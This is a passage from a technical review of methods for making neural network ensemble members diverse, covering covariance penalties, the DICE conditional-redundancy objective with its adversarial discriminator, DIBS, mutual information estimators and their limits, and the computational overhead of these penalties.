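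Sheikh and Bölöni's penalties reward members for having weights of unequal overall size, measured with economists' indices of income inequality, such as the Gini coefficient. Weight size is only loosely linked to features, because a network can often enlarge the weights of one layer and shrink those of the next without changing its function. Still, the results on three games were good. With up to four networks and five runs per setting, the best versions at least doubled the score on Pixelcopter and raised it by at least half on Asterix. These figures are inflated because Sheikh and Bölöni chose the best of five penalties for each game and the best of four strengths. But all the penalties beat the unpenalised ensembles, with two exceptions on Asterix. This supports keeping the members different in Q-learning, but it does not test a CKA penalty.

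### Many heads on shared features

Gillis and Spadon compared weight orthogonality directly with a covariance penalty. Their ensembles share one network up to its final features, and each member is only a small "head" on top. Such heads are cheap to run but tend to become nearly identical. The covariance penalty places the centred activations of all $K$ heads side by side in one matrix $Z$, with $D$ activations per head and $N$ examples, and adds

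$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^{\top}Z-I\right\rVert_F^2$$

to the loss. The entries that link different heads should be zero, and the ones on the diagonal keep every activation's variance near 1, which closes the shrinking loophole. With 32 heads of 32 activations each, the matrix has 1,024 rows, so no batch of fewer than 1,025 images can reach the target exactly.

The clearest test used the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, with 32 two-layer heads and ten runs. Gillis and Spadon measured functional diversity as 1 minus the average linear CKA between the heads' activations. They also measured how much the heads' predictions varied and how well disagreement among the heads identified the digits 5 to 9 as unfamiliar.

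| Shared features and measure | No penalty | Orthogonal weights | Covariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, functional diversity | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.520 |
| Frozen, prediction variance (thousandths) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Frozen, unfamiliar digits (ROC area) | 0.888 | 0.887 | 0.944 |
| Trained with the heads, functional diversity | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Trained with the heads, unfamiliar digits (ROC area) | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.969 |
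| Trained with the heads, calibration error | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% |

Making the weights orthogonal had almost no effect, because the penalty acted on each head's first layer and the second layer could undo it. The same penalty helps in single-layer heads, where the weights produce the logits directly. On CIFAR-10 with a frozen ResNet-18, it raised the area under the ROC curve for similar but unfamiliar images from 0.812 to 0.843.

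The diversity score's rise to 0.520 overstates the success of the covariance penalty, because the penalty directly reduces the cross-covariances in the numerator of CKA. The score was therefore almost bound to improve. Gillis and Spadon also describe the score as unaffected by any invertible linear change to the activations, which is not true of linear CKA. The variance of the predictions, a more independent check, rose sixfold on average, but its standard deviation over the ten runs was larger than its mean. The better detection of unfamiliar digits is stronger evidence that the penalty helped, and it came with no loss of accuracy.

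On the frozen ResNet-18, a penalty weight of about 0.5 worked best, with ROC areas of 0.858 for unfamiliar images similar to the familiar ones and 0.912 for very different ones. At a weight of 4, these fell to 0.765 and 0.833, even though measured diversity kept rising. Two-layer heads without any penalty reached only 0.725 and 0.758. But the frozen network's highest class probability, used without an ensemble, did about as well as the best penalty weight, scoring 0.859 and 0.909.

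On a weaker network, which had 81% accuracy on five CIFAR-10 classes, more diverse heads were worse at detecting the five held-out classes. Ten heads with the covariance penalty had a far higher prediction variance than ten heads with orthogonal weights (0.0093 against 0.00005) and a lower calibration error (9.0% against 13.5%), but a smaller area under the ROC curve for detection (0.591 against 0.644). Ten separately trained networks had an area of 0.666, a prediction variance of 0.0221 and a calibration error of 3.5%. Unlike separate networks, which can each extract different information from an image, heads on a frozen network can only differ in how they use the features it already provides.

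## Redundancy between features, with and without the label

The features of accurate members must overlap, because each member's features must identify the true class. A covariance penalty penalises this overlap too. *DICE* penalises only the information that two members' features share beyond the true class, which requires a measure of dependence conditioned on the label.

### Counting shared bits

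In information theory, the entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label with 100 equally likely classes has 6.6 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in this uncertainty from learning a second variable, and conditional mutual information is the reduction that remains for someone who already knows the label $Y$:

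$$I(Z_1;Z_2) = H(Z_1)-H(Z_1|Z_2),\qquad I(Z_1;Z_2|Y) = H(Z_1|Y)-H(Z_1|Z_2,Y)$$

Conditional mutual information is the mutual information within each class, averaged over the classes. Both quantities are symmetric in $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent, and the conditional version is zero only if they are independent within every class.

In the earlier example of a feature and its square, the covariance is zero but the mutual information is 0.92 bits, the entire entropy of the square. Reordering, rescaling or any other invertible change to a member's features also leaves mutual information the same, so training cannot lower it through the changes that make members appear less similar under distances and CKA.

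Because of this insensitivity, the measure can be high whatever the networks have learned. If a network gives each of 50,000 training images a different feature vector, the vector identifies the image, so any two such networks share log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits on the training set. The measure is useful only if the features contain some noise. In DICE, each member therefore computes a mean and a variance for every feature, and training uses a random draw from the distribution they define.

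### One label and two backgrounds

Suppose a data set has two equally common classes, so the label $Y$ carries 1 bit of information. Each image also has a background detail $B$, which carries 1 bit and is independent of $Y$. If the features of both ensemble members encode $Y$ and $B$, they share 2 bits, or 1 bit once the label is known. The members could instead encode separate details, $B_1$ and $B_2$, such as the left and right sides of the background.

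| First member's features | Second member's features | Shared bits | Shared bits given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ and $B$ | $Y$ and $B$ | 2 | 1 |
| $Y$ and $B_1$ | $Y$ and $B_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $Y$ and $B_1$ | $B_2$ only | 0 | 0 |

An unconditional penalty is lowest in the last row, where the second member can no longer classify anything. A conditional penalty is already zero in the second row, so discarding information about the label would not reduce it further.

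### From the information bottleneck to DICE

Both of Rame and Cord's objectives build on the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (2000) introduced in *The information bottleneck method*. It chooses features $Z$ of an input $X$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,I(X;Z) - I(Y;Z)$$

The first term, compression, penalises all the information the features retain about the input. The second, relevance, rewards the information they retain about the label, and β sets the balance between them. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), mutual information seems to have been chosen for both terms by intuition at first, and a connection with a coding problem came later.

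Compression in this form also penalises information about the label. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, aims for features that keep all the information the input holds about the label and nothing else. Because a network computes its features from the input alone, the excess is

$$I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) - I(Y;Z)$$

For features that encode $Y$ and $B$, this excess is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the information about the background. The conditional entropy bottleneck replaces $I(X;Z)$ in the compression term with this excess.

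Rame and Cord extend both versions to two members. Their unconditional objective adds up the members' information bottlenecks and penalises everything their features share:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big[I(X;Z_1)+I(X;Z_2)\big]-\big[I(Y;Z_1)+I(Y;Z_2)\big]+\delta\,I(Z_1;Z_2)$$

The DICE objective conditions the first and last terms on the label:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big[I(X;Z_1|Y)+I(X;Z_2|Y)\big]-\big[I(Y;Z_1)+I(Y;Z_2)\big]+\delta\,I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)$$

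The DICE objective has three parts: conditional compression, relevance, and conditional redundancy, which is weighted by δ. In the example with separate backgrounds, suppose the second member drops the label. Relevance falls by 1 bit, which raises either objective by 1. Under the unconditional objective, the compression term also falls by 1/β and the redundancy term by δ, so dropping the label lowers the total if 1/β + δ is greater than 1. Under DICE, neither term falls. The unconditional penalty is therefore safe in this example if it is weak enough. In practice, Rame and Cord had to use lower weights for it than for the conditional penalty, and found that it gave less accurate members at the same diversity.

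The two objectives differ fundamentally only in the redundancy term. Fischer shows that, for a single network, the information bottleneck and the conditional bottleneck are the same objective with β shifted by one. They differ in practice because they have to be approximated for training. The usual approximation of the information bottleneck pulls the features of all images towards one common distribution, while that of the conditional bottleneck pulls them towards a separate distribution for each class.

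Perfect conditional compression would make the redundancy term unnecessary, because two members cannot share more excess information than either has, so $I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)$ is never larger than $I(X;Z_1|Y)$. Real features always retain some excess information, and Rame and Cord argue that it is most harmful when both members retain the same part.

### DIBS, a relative of the unconditional objective

*Diversity inducing Information Bottleneck in Model Ensembles* (Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar method, DIBS, at about the same time. The ensemble members are heads on a shared network, and each head turns the shared features into its own random features. Training combines an information bottleneck for each head with a discriminator, an auxiliary network that scores pairs of feature samples.

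The discriminator learns to give high scores to pairs from different heads and pairs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and low scores to pairs that combine a head's sample with a normal one. The heads learn to lower the scores of pairs from different heads, and to raise the scores of pairs from the same head and pairs that include a normal sample.

Rame and Cord interpret this loss as an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Mutual information is a related divergence that measures how much the joint distribution of two variables differs from the one they would have if they were independent. Rame and Cord therefore consider DIBS nearly equivalent to their unconditional objective. They add that the remaining differences reduced performance in their experiments, but give no figures.

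The stated aims of the two methods are less alike. Sinha and colleagues want the heads' feature distributions for an image to be easy to tell apart, but the heads can meet this aim without sharing less information. For example, if one head always produced the negative of another's features, their distributions for an image could be far apart even though each head's features would determine the other's.

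The reported results are good. The table shows the accuracy in per cent and the reported spread for small networks trained on MNIST digits. The distance penalty, an earlier method, pushes members' features apart by Euclidean distance. In the last row, the networks keep their early layers fixed and learn to read photographed house numbers.

| Test | Independent | Distance penalty | DIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
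| Digits shifted by up to 10 pixels | 37.84 ± 1.05 | 39.06 ± 0.98 | 41.38 ± 1.00 |
| Digits rotated by up to 45 degrees | 87.09 ± 0.31 | 87.82 ± 0.16 | 88.90 ± 0.17 |
| Digits in new colours | 97.63 ± 0.49 | 97.61 ± 0.38 | 98.20 ± 0.63 |
| Transfer to house numbers | 43.11 ± 2.10 | 47.05 ± 1.62 | 50.09 ± 0.97 |

DIBS also improved the detection of unfamiliar images, but the size of the gain depended on the type of image. For ensembles trained on CIFAR-100, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.682 to 0.806 when the unfamiliar images were random noise, but only from 0.689 to 0.701 when they were cropped photographs. None of these comparisons includes the bottleneck without the diversity loss, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from diversity.

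### From shared features to shared errors

A penalty on features helps an ensemble only if it changes the predictions. The link is the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a variable cannot add information about anything else. Each member computes its prediction $P_i$ from its own features alone, so

$$I(P_1;P_2|Y)\le I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)$$

If two members' features are independent within each class, their predictions are too, and so are their errors. If each member is wrong on 10% of every class, both are wrong on 1% of images, compared with 10% if they made identical errors.

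The guarantee holds only within classes. If both members are always right on one of two equally common classes and wrong on 20% of the other, each has a 10% error rate overall, but they are both wrong on 2% of images rather than 1%. The guarantee also requires the conditional redundancy to be very close to zero. With 10% errors in every class, a conditional redundancy of just 0.007 bits can double the joint errors from 1% to 2%. Any estimate used in training would need to be very precise to rule out a redundancy that small.

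The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, because two members may both encode the background while their final layers ignore it. This redundancy is harmless, and removing it changes no prediction.

### Evidence that is useful only in combination

An older line of work gives conditional redundancy the opposite sign. Gavin Brown, in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Multiple Classifier Systems*, expands the information that an ensemble's members jointly carry about the label. For two members, the expansion is

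$$I(Z_1,Z_2;Y)=I(Z_1;Y)+I(Z_2;Y)-I(Z_1;Z_2)+I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)$$

DICE penalises the last term, but here a larger value means more information. Brown concludes that ensembles need strong correlations within each class. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) also finds a plus sign on this term for ensembles of language models that judge statements true or false. Its formula assumes that errors do not depend on the label, so the term is the information that the members' errors share.

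The plus sign can mislead, because the terms do not change independently of one another. Take two members that each guess a fair-coin label and are wrong 10% of the time in both classes:

| When the members are wrong | Shared bits | Shared bits given the label | Joint information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same images | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Independently | 0.320 | 0 | 0.742 |
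| Never on the same image | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.800 |

Compared with independent errors, identical errors add 0.469 bits through the last term of Brown's formula but lose 0.680 bits through the term before it, so reducing conditional redundancy is right in this case. But the best pair in the table has slightly dependent errors, because its members are never wrong together. Negative correlation learning rewards this kind of dependence. Mutual information does not distinguish it from the harmful kind, so DICE penalises both, though the penalty for this pair is only 0.016 bits.

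The conflict is greatest when the label is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, so it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If each member encodes one flip, their features are independent and share 0 bits. But given the label, either flip determines the other, so the features share 1 bit. DICE penalises this pair as heavily as two members that encode the same irrelevant background, even though the pair's features together determine the label exactly.

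In an ordinary ensemble, this hardly matters. Neither coin alone gives any information about the label, so each member can only assign 50% to both classes, and averaging these predictions still gives 50%. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem called combination loss, which is the uncertainty about the label given the ensemble's final answer minus the uncertainty given all the members' outputs. Here it would be 1 bit if the members output the coins themselves, but it is zero for their 50% predictions, which have already lost the information. In the paper's experiments with language models, a theory that ignored combination loss failed to predict how different ensembles would rank.

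Complementary evidence matters when one classifier receives all the features together. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) warn in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* that the common advice to avoid correlated features is not strictly correct in that setting. The DICE penalty is therefore better suited to members that predict separately than to features that a later network combines.

### Difficulty, shortcuts and groups of three

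The label doesn't reveal how hard an image is, so members can share that information too. Suppose half the images in each of two equally common classes are blurred, and each member errs on 20% of blurred images and on no sharp ones. If both members' features record the blur, they share 1 bit given the label. But this bit is useful because it indicates when a member should be less confident. Without it, a member has to give every guess 90% confidence, and its average cross-entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.47 bits.

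Discarding the blur reduces the conditional redundancy from 1 bit to 0.11. In this example, the DICE objective favours discarding it once δ exceeds about 0.12, even without counting the reduction in the compression term. Rame and Cord used weights between 0.1 and 0.25 on CIFAR-100, though figures from such a simple example do not carry over directly. Discarding the blur does not make the errors independent. Both members still fail only on blurred images, and they are wrong together on 2% of all images, as before.

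Shared difficulty also limits large ensembles. Turkmen and colleagues model each member's error as depending on a hidden normal variable, with the same correlation ρ between every pair of members. If each member has an error rate ε, the error of the best possible combination of infinitely many members is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10% errors per member, the limit is 4.9% at a correlation of 0.6 and 0.2% at a correlation of 0.2.

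Conditioning on the label can also hide a shared weakness. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background is constant within each class. Two members that rely entirely on the background then have zero conditional redundancy, yet both will misclassify a cow on a beach. If the pattern holds for 95% of the images in each class, they share 0.29 bits given the label, compared with 1 bit for a background unrelated to the class. The penalty therefore weakens as the shortcut becomes more reliable. It is better suited to the case Rame and Cord describe, a background detail rarely found in other images of the same class.

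With more than two members, DICE sums the conditional redundancy over all pairs. This misses dependence that appears only in larger groups. Suppose that, besides the label, one member encodes the result of a fair coin flip, another encodes a second, independent flip, and a third encodes the exclusive-or of the two. Given the label, no two members share any information, but any two together determine the third. Rame and Cord leave out the terms for larger groups because their number grows exponentially with the number of members. Ten members form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more.

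The importance of these missing terms depends on the loss. The squared error of an average depends only on individual members and pairs, so higher-order dependence cannot change it, but it can change the error of a majority vote. If three members are each wrong on 10% of images and each pair is wrong together on 1%, the vote can be wrong on 1% to 3% of images, depending on how often all three fail at once. Conditional compression gives some protection, because the excess information in one member's features also caps how much those features can share with any group of other members.

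## Estimating conditional redundancy with an adversarial network

*DICE* estimates conditional redundancy from samples while the members train, because nobody can list every possible outcome and its probability for the features of an image network, as one can for coin flips. It uses a discriminator that learns to recognise when two feature vectors come from the same image.

### Why counting does not work

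Mutual information is hard to estimate by the obvious method, which is to divide each feature's range into bins and count how often each combination occurs. Even with only two bins per feature, high and low, a member's 64 features allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion. In a batch of 128 images, nearly every image is likely to have a unique combination. The counts then give a mutual information of log₂ 128 = 7 bits whatever the members have learned, just as distinct feature vectors did for the full training set.

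Other estimators use the distances between neighbouring samples to estimate their density. *CCMI* (Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan, 2019) tested the most widely used of these on artificial data with known answers. That estimator gave no reasonable estimates beyond 5 dimensions. At 20 dimensions, increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 50,000 did not help.

### Replacing the count with an optimisation

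Conditional redundancy also measures how much two distributions of feature pairs differ. A one-image pair contains both members' features for the same image. A two-image pair combines one member's features for an image with the other member's features for a different image of the same class, so the two halves are independent given the class. If $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of one-image and two-image pairs, the conditional redundancy is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over one-image pairs. The unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

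The ratio $p/q$ is as hard to calculate as the redundancy itself. The Donsker–Varadhan formula avoids it by searching over functions $T$ that assign a score to each pair:

$$I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)=\sup_T\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[T]-\ln \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[e^{T}\big]\Big)$$

The first average is over one-image pairs and the second over two-image pairs. The logarithm of the second average is the normalising term, which cancels any constant added to all the scores. The supremum is the highest value that any choice of $T$ can approach.

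Suppose each image has its own fair coin flip, unrelated to its class, and both members' features record it. The two members' features always match when they come from the same image and match half the time when they come from different images. The true conditional redundancy is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats.

| Score for a matching pair | Score for a mismatched pair | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
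| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.645 |
| 0.693 | −∞ | 0.693 |

No function gives more than the true value, so with exact averages each one provides a lower bound. The best function is $\ln(p/q)$, which here is ln 2 for a match and minus infinity for a mismatch. (*DICE* prints the best function as the ratio itself, but it is the ratio's logarithm.)

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, made $T$ a neural network and trained it to maximise the formula. Their method, MINE, estimates ordinary mutual information, so it can create independent pairs by shuffling one variable within the batch. Its estimates matched the true value for two correlated normal variables, and were clearly more accurate than a nearest-neighbour estimator's for 20-dimensional variables. Its batch gradients are biased because the expected logarithm of a batch average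 differs from the logarithm of the true average. They reduced this bias with a moving average over batches.

MINE is still in use. *MINERVA* (2025) builds on it to select input variables for prediction, and *ML-PWS* (2025) presents an estimator for experimental time series and shows that it computes a special case of MINE's bound. But Mukherjee and colleagues found MINE sensitive to its settings and unstable in high dimensions, where its estimates could suddenly turn negative.

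They proposed training a classifier instead. It learns by ordinary cross-entropy to distinguish the two sorts of pair, and outputs the probability $w$ that a pair is of the dependent sort. With equal numbers of each, the ideal output is $w = p/(p+q)$, so

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{p}{q}$$

Cross-entropy contains no logarithm of an average, so its batch gradients are unbiased. The ratio is correct only if the classifier is calibrated.

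The classifier must also be flexible enough to detect the dependence. Mukherjee and colleagues show that a linear classifier fails even for two correlated normal variables. Telling dependent pairs from independent ones requires the product of the two variables, which a linear classifier cannot compute. It therefore outputs 0.5 for every pair, and the estimated mutual information is zero however strong the correlation.

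Conditioning is usually the difficult part because it requires independent pairs that share a value of the conditioning variable. If that variable is continuous, no two samples share a value exactly, so Mukherjee and colleagues had to generate artificial pairs or swap values between near neighbours. A class label avoids this problem because an image can be paired with any other image of the same class.

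Their tests are only loosely comparable to DICE. They mostly measured the dependence between two single numbers given a variable with up to 200 dimensions, whereas DICE measures the dependence between two long feature vectors given a single label. On non-linear data, their estimates were close to the truth up to 20 dimensions but inaccurate beyond that. Their most accurate method subtracted one mutual information estimate from another, while DICE estimates conditional mutual information directly. Direct estimation may work better in DICE than in their tests because DICE does not need artificial pairs, which can add errors.

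### The DICE training loop

For two members, each round of training works as follows:

1. Both members process a batch of labelled images, and each draws its noisy features for every image from a normal distribution.
2. The program forms one-image and two-image pairs from these vectors.
3. The discriminator takes several gradient steps to tell the two sorts of pair apart. It also receives the class label, because the ratio can differ between classes.
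4. The members take one step with the discriminator held fixed. They minimise the classification and compression terms of the DICE objective, plus δ times the average of $\ln[w/(1-w)]$ over one-image pairs.

The members and the discriminator have opposite aims, which is why the method is called adversarial.

When the discriminator's output $w$ is 0.5, the log-ratio is 0 and the pair is equally likely to be of either kind. When $w$ is 0.8, the log-ratio is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The log-ratio is also the discriminator's logit, so the penalty's slope with respect to the logit is always 1. If the members minimised $\ln w$ instead, the slope would be $1-w$, which is close to 0 where redundancy is most obvious, when the discriminator is almost certain that two vectors come from one image.

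DICE leaves out the normalising term, which makes no difference if the discriminator is perfect. The average of $p/q$ over two-image pairs is the total probability under $p$, which is 1, so the term is $\log 1 = 0$. The gradient is also unaffected, because for any feature vector of one member, the ratio averages to 1 over the other member's independent vectors. A small change in one member's features therefore leaves the average at 1.

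With an imperfect discriminator, the normalising term would partly correct the estimate but also add noise. Rame and Cord trained an ensemble of four ResNet-32 branches on CIFAR-100 and measured 77.40% accuracy with the term and 77.51% without it, a difference within the spread between runs.

The numbers of one-image and two-image pairs need not be equal. With $k$ two-image pairs for every one-image pair, the ideal output becomes $p/(p+kq)$, and

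$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w}=\ln\frac{p}{q}-\ln k$$

On CIFAR-100, DICE uses four two-image pairs per one-image pair, which lowers every log-ratio by ln 4 = 1.39.

| Discriminator output | Log-ratio from the output | True log-ratio, equal numbers | True log-ratio, four to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

The constant does not affect the members' gradients. It matters only when interpreting the penalty as an amount of redundancy, because independent features would give −1.39 instead of 0.

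### Keeping the training stable

The discriminator has to keep learning because the members' features change during training. If it falls behind, it is fitted to features the members no longer produce, and the members can lower the penalty just by changing faster than it learns. DICE therefore trains the discriminator for four steps for each training step of the members.

Rame and Cord also clip extreme values. A discriminator output of 0.9999 corresponds to a log-ratio of 9.2, so without clipping, a few pairs that the discriminator classifies with near certainty could dominate a batch.

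The two images in a two-image pair must belong to the same class, but in a random batch of 128 images from 100 equally common classes, about 28% of the images have no other image of their class. A memory of features from earlier batches therefore supplies partners. These stored features are slightly out of date, so if only two-image pairs contain them, the discriminator could learn to recognise old features instead of checking whether the vectors share anything about an image.

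The penalty weights start low and rise during training. Early on, the members' features contain little information about the class, and a strong penalty could interfere with learning it.

The noise in the features may be the most important safeguard. Without it, an image always produces the same two vectors, so a flexible discriminator could memorise which vectors belong together and push the log-ratio towards infinity. The mutual information itself would be infinite if one member's continuous features exactly determined the other's. Noise makes the two distributions overlap, so the ratio stays finite and changes gradually as the features change. Compression keeps the noise from becoming negligible by pulling each feature distribution towards one shared by its whole class.

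Rame and Cord report that results were unstable without compression, and average accuracy in the four-branch ensemble fell from 77.51% to 77.09%. Adding noise to the features, still without compression, raised it to 77.33%, which suggests that much of compression's benefit comes from noise.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-100

An ensemble of five separate ResNet-32 networks trained with DICE reached 78.41% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Independent training gave 77.82% with five networks and 78.36% with seven. The penalty improved accuracy about as much as adding two networks did, without the extra computation at test time.

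The four-branch ensemble provides the more detailed comparison:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent | 76.78% |
| Compression only | 76.98% |
| Compression and unconditional redundancy | 77.30% |
| Compression and conditional redundancy (DICE) | 77.51% |

Compression explains little of the improvement. The conditional penalty adds another 0.53 points, so the discriminator evidently helps. The evidence that conditioning on the label helps is weaker. The conditional penalty beats the unconditional one by 0.21 points, but accuracies for similar four-branch ensembles vary by about 0.2 points between runs. With three runs per setting, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.16 points, only slightly less than the lead. The theory gives a reason to expect a lead, but these accuracies alone are not enough to confirm it.

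The best penalty weight δ rose from 0.1 with two members to 0.25 with six, so anyone who changes the ensemble size should retune δ.

Rame and Cord also used the trained discriminator to detect unfamiliar images. The members learn to remove redundant detail only from images like those in the training set. Their features for an unfamiliar image might still share such detail, and the discriminator could then recognise them as coming from one image. But the true class of a new image is unknown, so the discriminator has to use the predicted class instead. It has also never been trained on features from unfamiliar images, so its output may not be meaningful for them.

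All these accuracy results come from photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Larger data sets would make the estimation harder. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, about 88% of the images in a random batch of 128 would be the only one of their class, so the method would depend much more on its memory. The feature vectors would also be longer, since a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, eight times the largest number in *DICE*.

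Experiments with related methods have used larger data sets, but they do not test this estimator. Sinha and colleagues evaluated DIBS, which trains a discriminator for a different objective, on TinyImageNet and on the scene photographs of MIT Places 2. *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (2022) tests another way of making features more diverse, on data sets up to the size of ImageNet. Ensemble members trained this way based their predictions on more varied parts of each image than independently trained members did. The ensembles also kept improving as they grew, while independently trained ensembles levelled off. These results make it more plausible that diverse features can help on large data sets, but not that a discriminator can measure conditional redundancy on them.

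### How much a sample can reveal

Estimating mutual information reliably becomes very difficult when there is a lot of it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain why for the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Suppose the scores range from 0 to $F$. In the most favourable sample, all $N$ dependent pairs score $F$ and all $N$ independent pairs score 0, which gives an estimate of $F$. But an event with a probability of $1/N$ has at least a one in four chance of not appearing in $N$ samples. If such an unseen pair scored $F$, it would add $e^F/N$ to the average inside the normalising term. An estimate that is meant to be a lower bound with high confidence must allow for this, so it cannot exceed

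$$F-\ln\frac{e^F}{N}=\ln N$$

For 128 pairs, the limit is 4.85 nats. McAllester and Stratos also prove that if any method gives a lower bound that is correct with 99% confidence for any distribution, that bound will almost never exceed $2\ln N+5$, or 14.7 nats for 128 samples.

Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that the required sample size did not grow exponentially. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof, which applied an inequality for bounded variables to the exponential of a bounded variable without allowing for the exponential's much larger range. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later proved error bounds for MINE that account for the network's limited size. These bounds rely on assumptions about the distributions that the impossibility result does not make.

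Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, locate the practical difficulty in the normalising term. Even if the exact ratio is available, its average over $n$ independent pairs has a variance of at least

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats. Suppose two members have 64 normally distributed features each, and within every class each feature has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the other member and none with the rest. The correlation is moderate, but over 64 features it adds up to 9.2 nats. With 128 independent pairs, the average in the normalising term has a standard deviation of at least 8.8, although its true value is 1. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) expresses the same limit as a sample size exponential in the mutual information, which here means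 about 10,000 samples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class.

DICE avoids much of this variance by dropping the normalising term. In the same example, with a perfect discriminator, the average log-ratio over 128 one-image pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.35 nats. The discriminator also learns from many batches rather than from just 128 images. Estimation also becomes easier as the penalty takes effect. If the correlations fall to 0.2, the redundancy is 1.3 nats, and the lower limit on the standard deviation of the normalising average falls from 8.8 to 0.15.

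However, the remaining average is no longer a lower bound. If the discriminator overstates every ratio, the redundancy estimate will be too high, and nothing in the formula corrects it. Song and Ermon propose keeping the normalising term but clipping the ratios inside it. On artificial data, this reduced the variance nearly a hundredfold compared with a related unclipped estimator, with similar bias. But clipping can increase bias in general, and *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization* (2020) describes it as sacrificing the quality of the estimate for lower variance.

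### Can a poor estimate still guide training?

Training requires a useful gradient but not an accurate estimate. A constant error, such as the one from the unequal numbers of pairs, disappears from the gradient. An estimate that is always half the true value has the same effect as halving δ. Song and Ermon make this point about constant factors, and McAllester and Stratos agree that estimators without guarantees may still be useful.

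Errors that depend on the features are more serious. Song and Ermon tested several estimators on pairs consisting of an image and a copy with its lower rows hidden. They then joined two independent images, and their two partial copies, into one larger pair, which should double the mutual information. The estimates from discriminator-like networks did not double unless very few rows were visible, and they hardly increased when many were. If DICE's discriminator levels off in the same way, removing one of many irrelevant details that members share would barely reduce the penalty. The penalty would then be weakest for the most redundant members. Song and Ermon conclude that success with such estimators may have little to do with optimising mutual information.

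Another problem is that DICE minimises its estimate. When training maximises a lower bound, the true mutual information is always at least as high as the bound. A low estimate, however, can mean either that the members share little information or that they encode what they share in a form the discriminator cannot detect, just as the linear classifier detected no dependence between correlated variables. Keeping the normalising term would not remove this problem, since a lower bound can be far below the true value.

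With compression already in place, adding the discriminator raised the four-branch ensemble's accuracy by more than three standard errors, so its gradient is useful in practice. But the gain may not have come from lower conditional redundancy, because adversarial training also disturbs the features in other ways, and the unconditional penalty achieved more than half of the same gain. One could test whether redundancy fell by freezing the trained members and training a new, larger discriminator on their features. If the new discriminator could easily recognise one-image pairs on held-out images, the members would have learned to evade the original one while remaining redundant.

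## What the penalties add to the cost of training

Even without a penalty, an ensemble of M independently trained networks takes about M times as much computation as one network. In *DICE*, a single ResNet-32 needs 0.14 GFLOPs (billion arithmetic operations) to classify a CIFAR-100 image, and four need 0.56. Because independent members exchange nothing during training, four can train on four machines in about the time one network takes, or one after another on a single machine in the memory one network needs.

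Training overhead is what a penalty adds to this baseline: the penalty's own computation, memory for holding several members at once, coordination between machines, auxiliary networks, and tuning of new settings. The timings below all come from runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), so they don't measure coordination between machines.

### How the arithmetic grows

Negative correlation learning adds the least computation. Its formula involves every pair of members but simplifies to each member's squared deviation from the ensemble mean. This requires only the mean and one squared difference per member and class, so the work grows linearly with the number of members.

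ADP inverts an M × M matrix for every image, which takes on the order of M³ operations, or about 125 for five members and 8,000 for twenty. A ResNet-20 takes tens of millions of operations per image, so the inversion would require about as much computation as the networks only in an ensemble of thousands.

The compute needed to compare the features of every pair of members grows quadratically with the size of the ensemble. Four members form 6 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. The compute needed for the networks grows only linearly, so the penalty's share of the total rises as members are added.

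The computation for CKA can also grow with the square of the batch size, because it compares every example with every other. With 128 examples and 64 features, building one member's table of similarities takes about a million multiplications, and comparing each pair of members then takes only 16,384 more. Linear CKA can avoid the tables by computing the cross-covariance of the features directly, which takes about half a million multiplications per pair and the same again for each member's own norm. With two members, this takes fewer multiplications than the tables, but with five it takes more. Either method's total is negligible next to the roughly 9 billion multiplications that one ResNet-32 takes to process the batch, though early convolutional layers have far more activations and take more computation to compare.

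### Measured times

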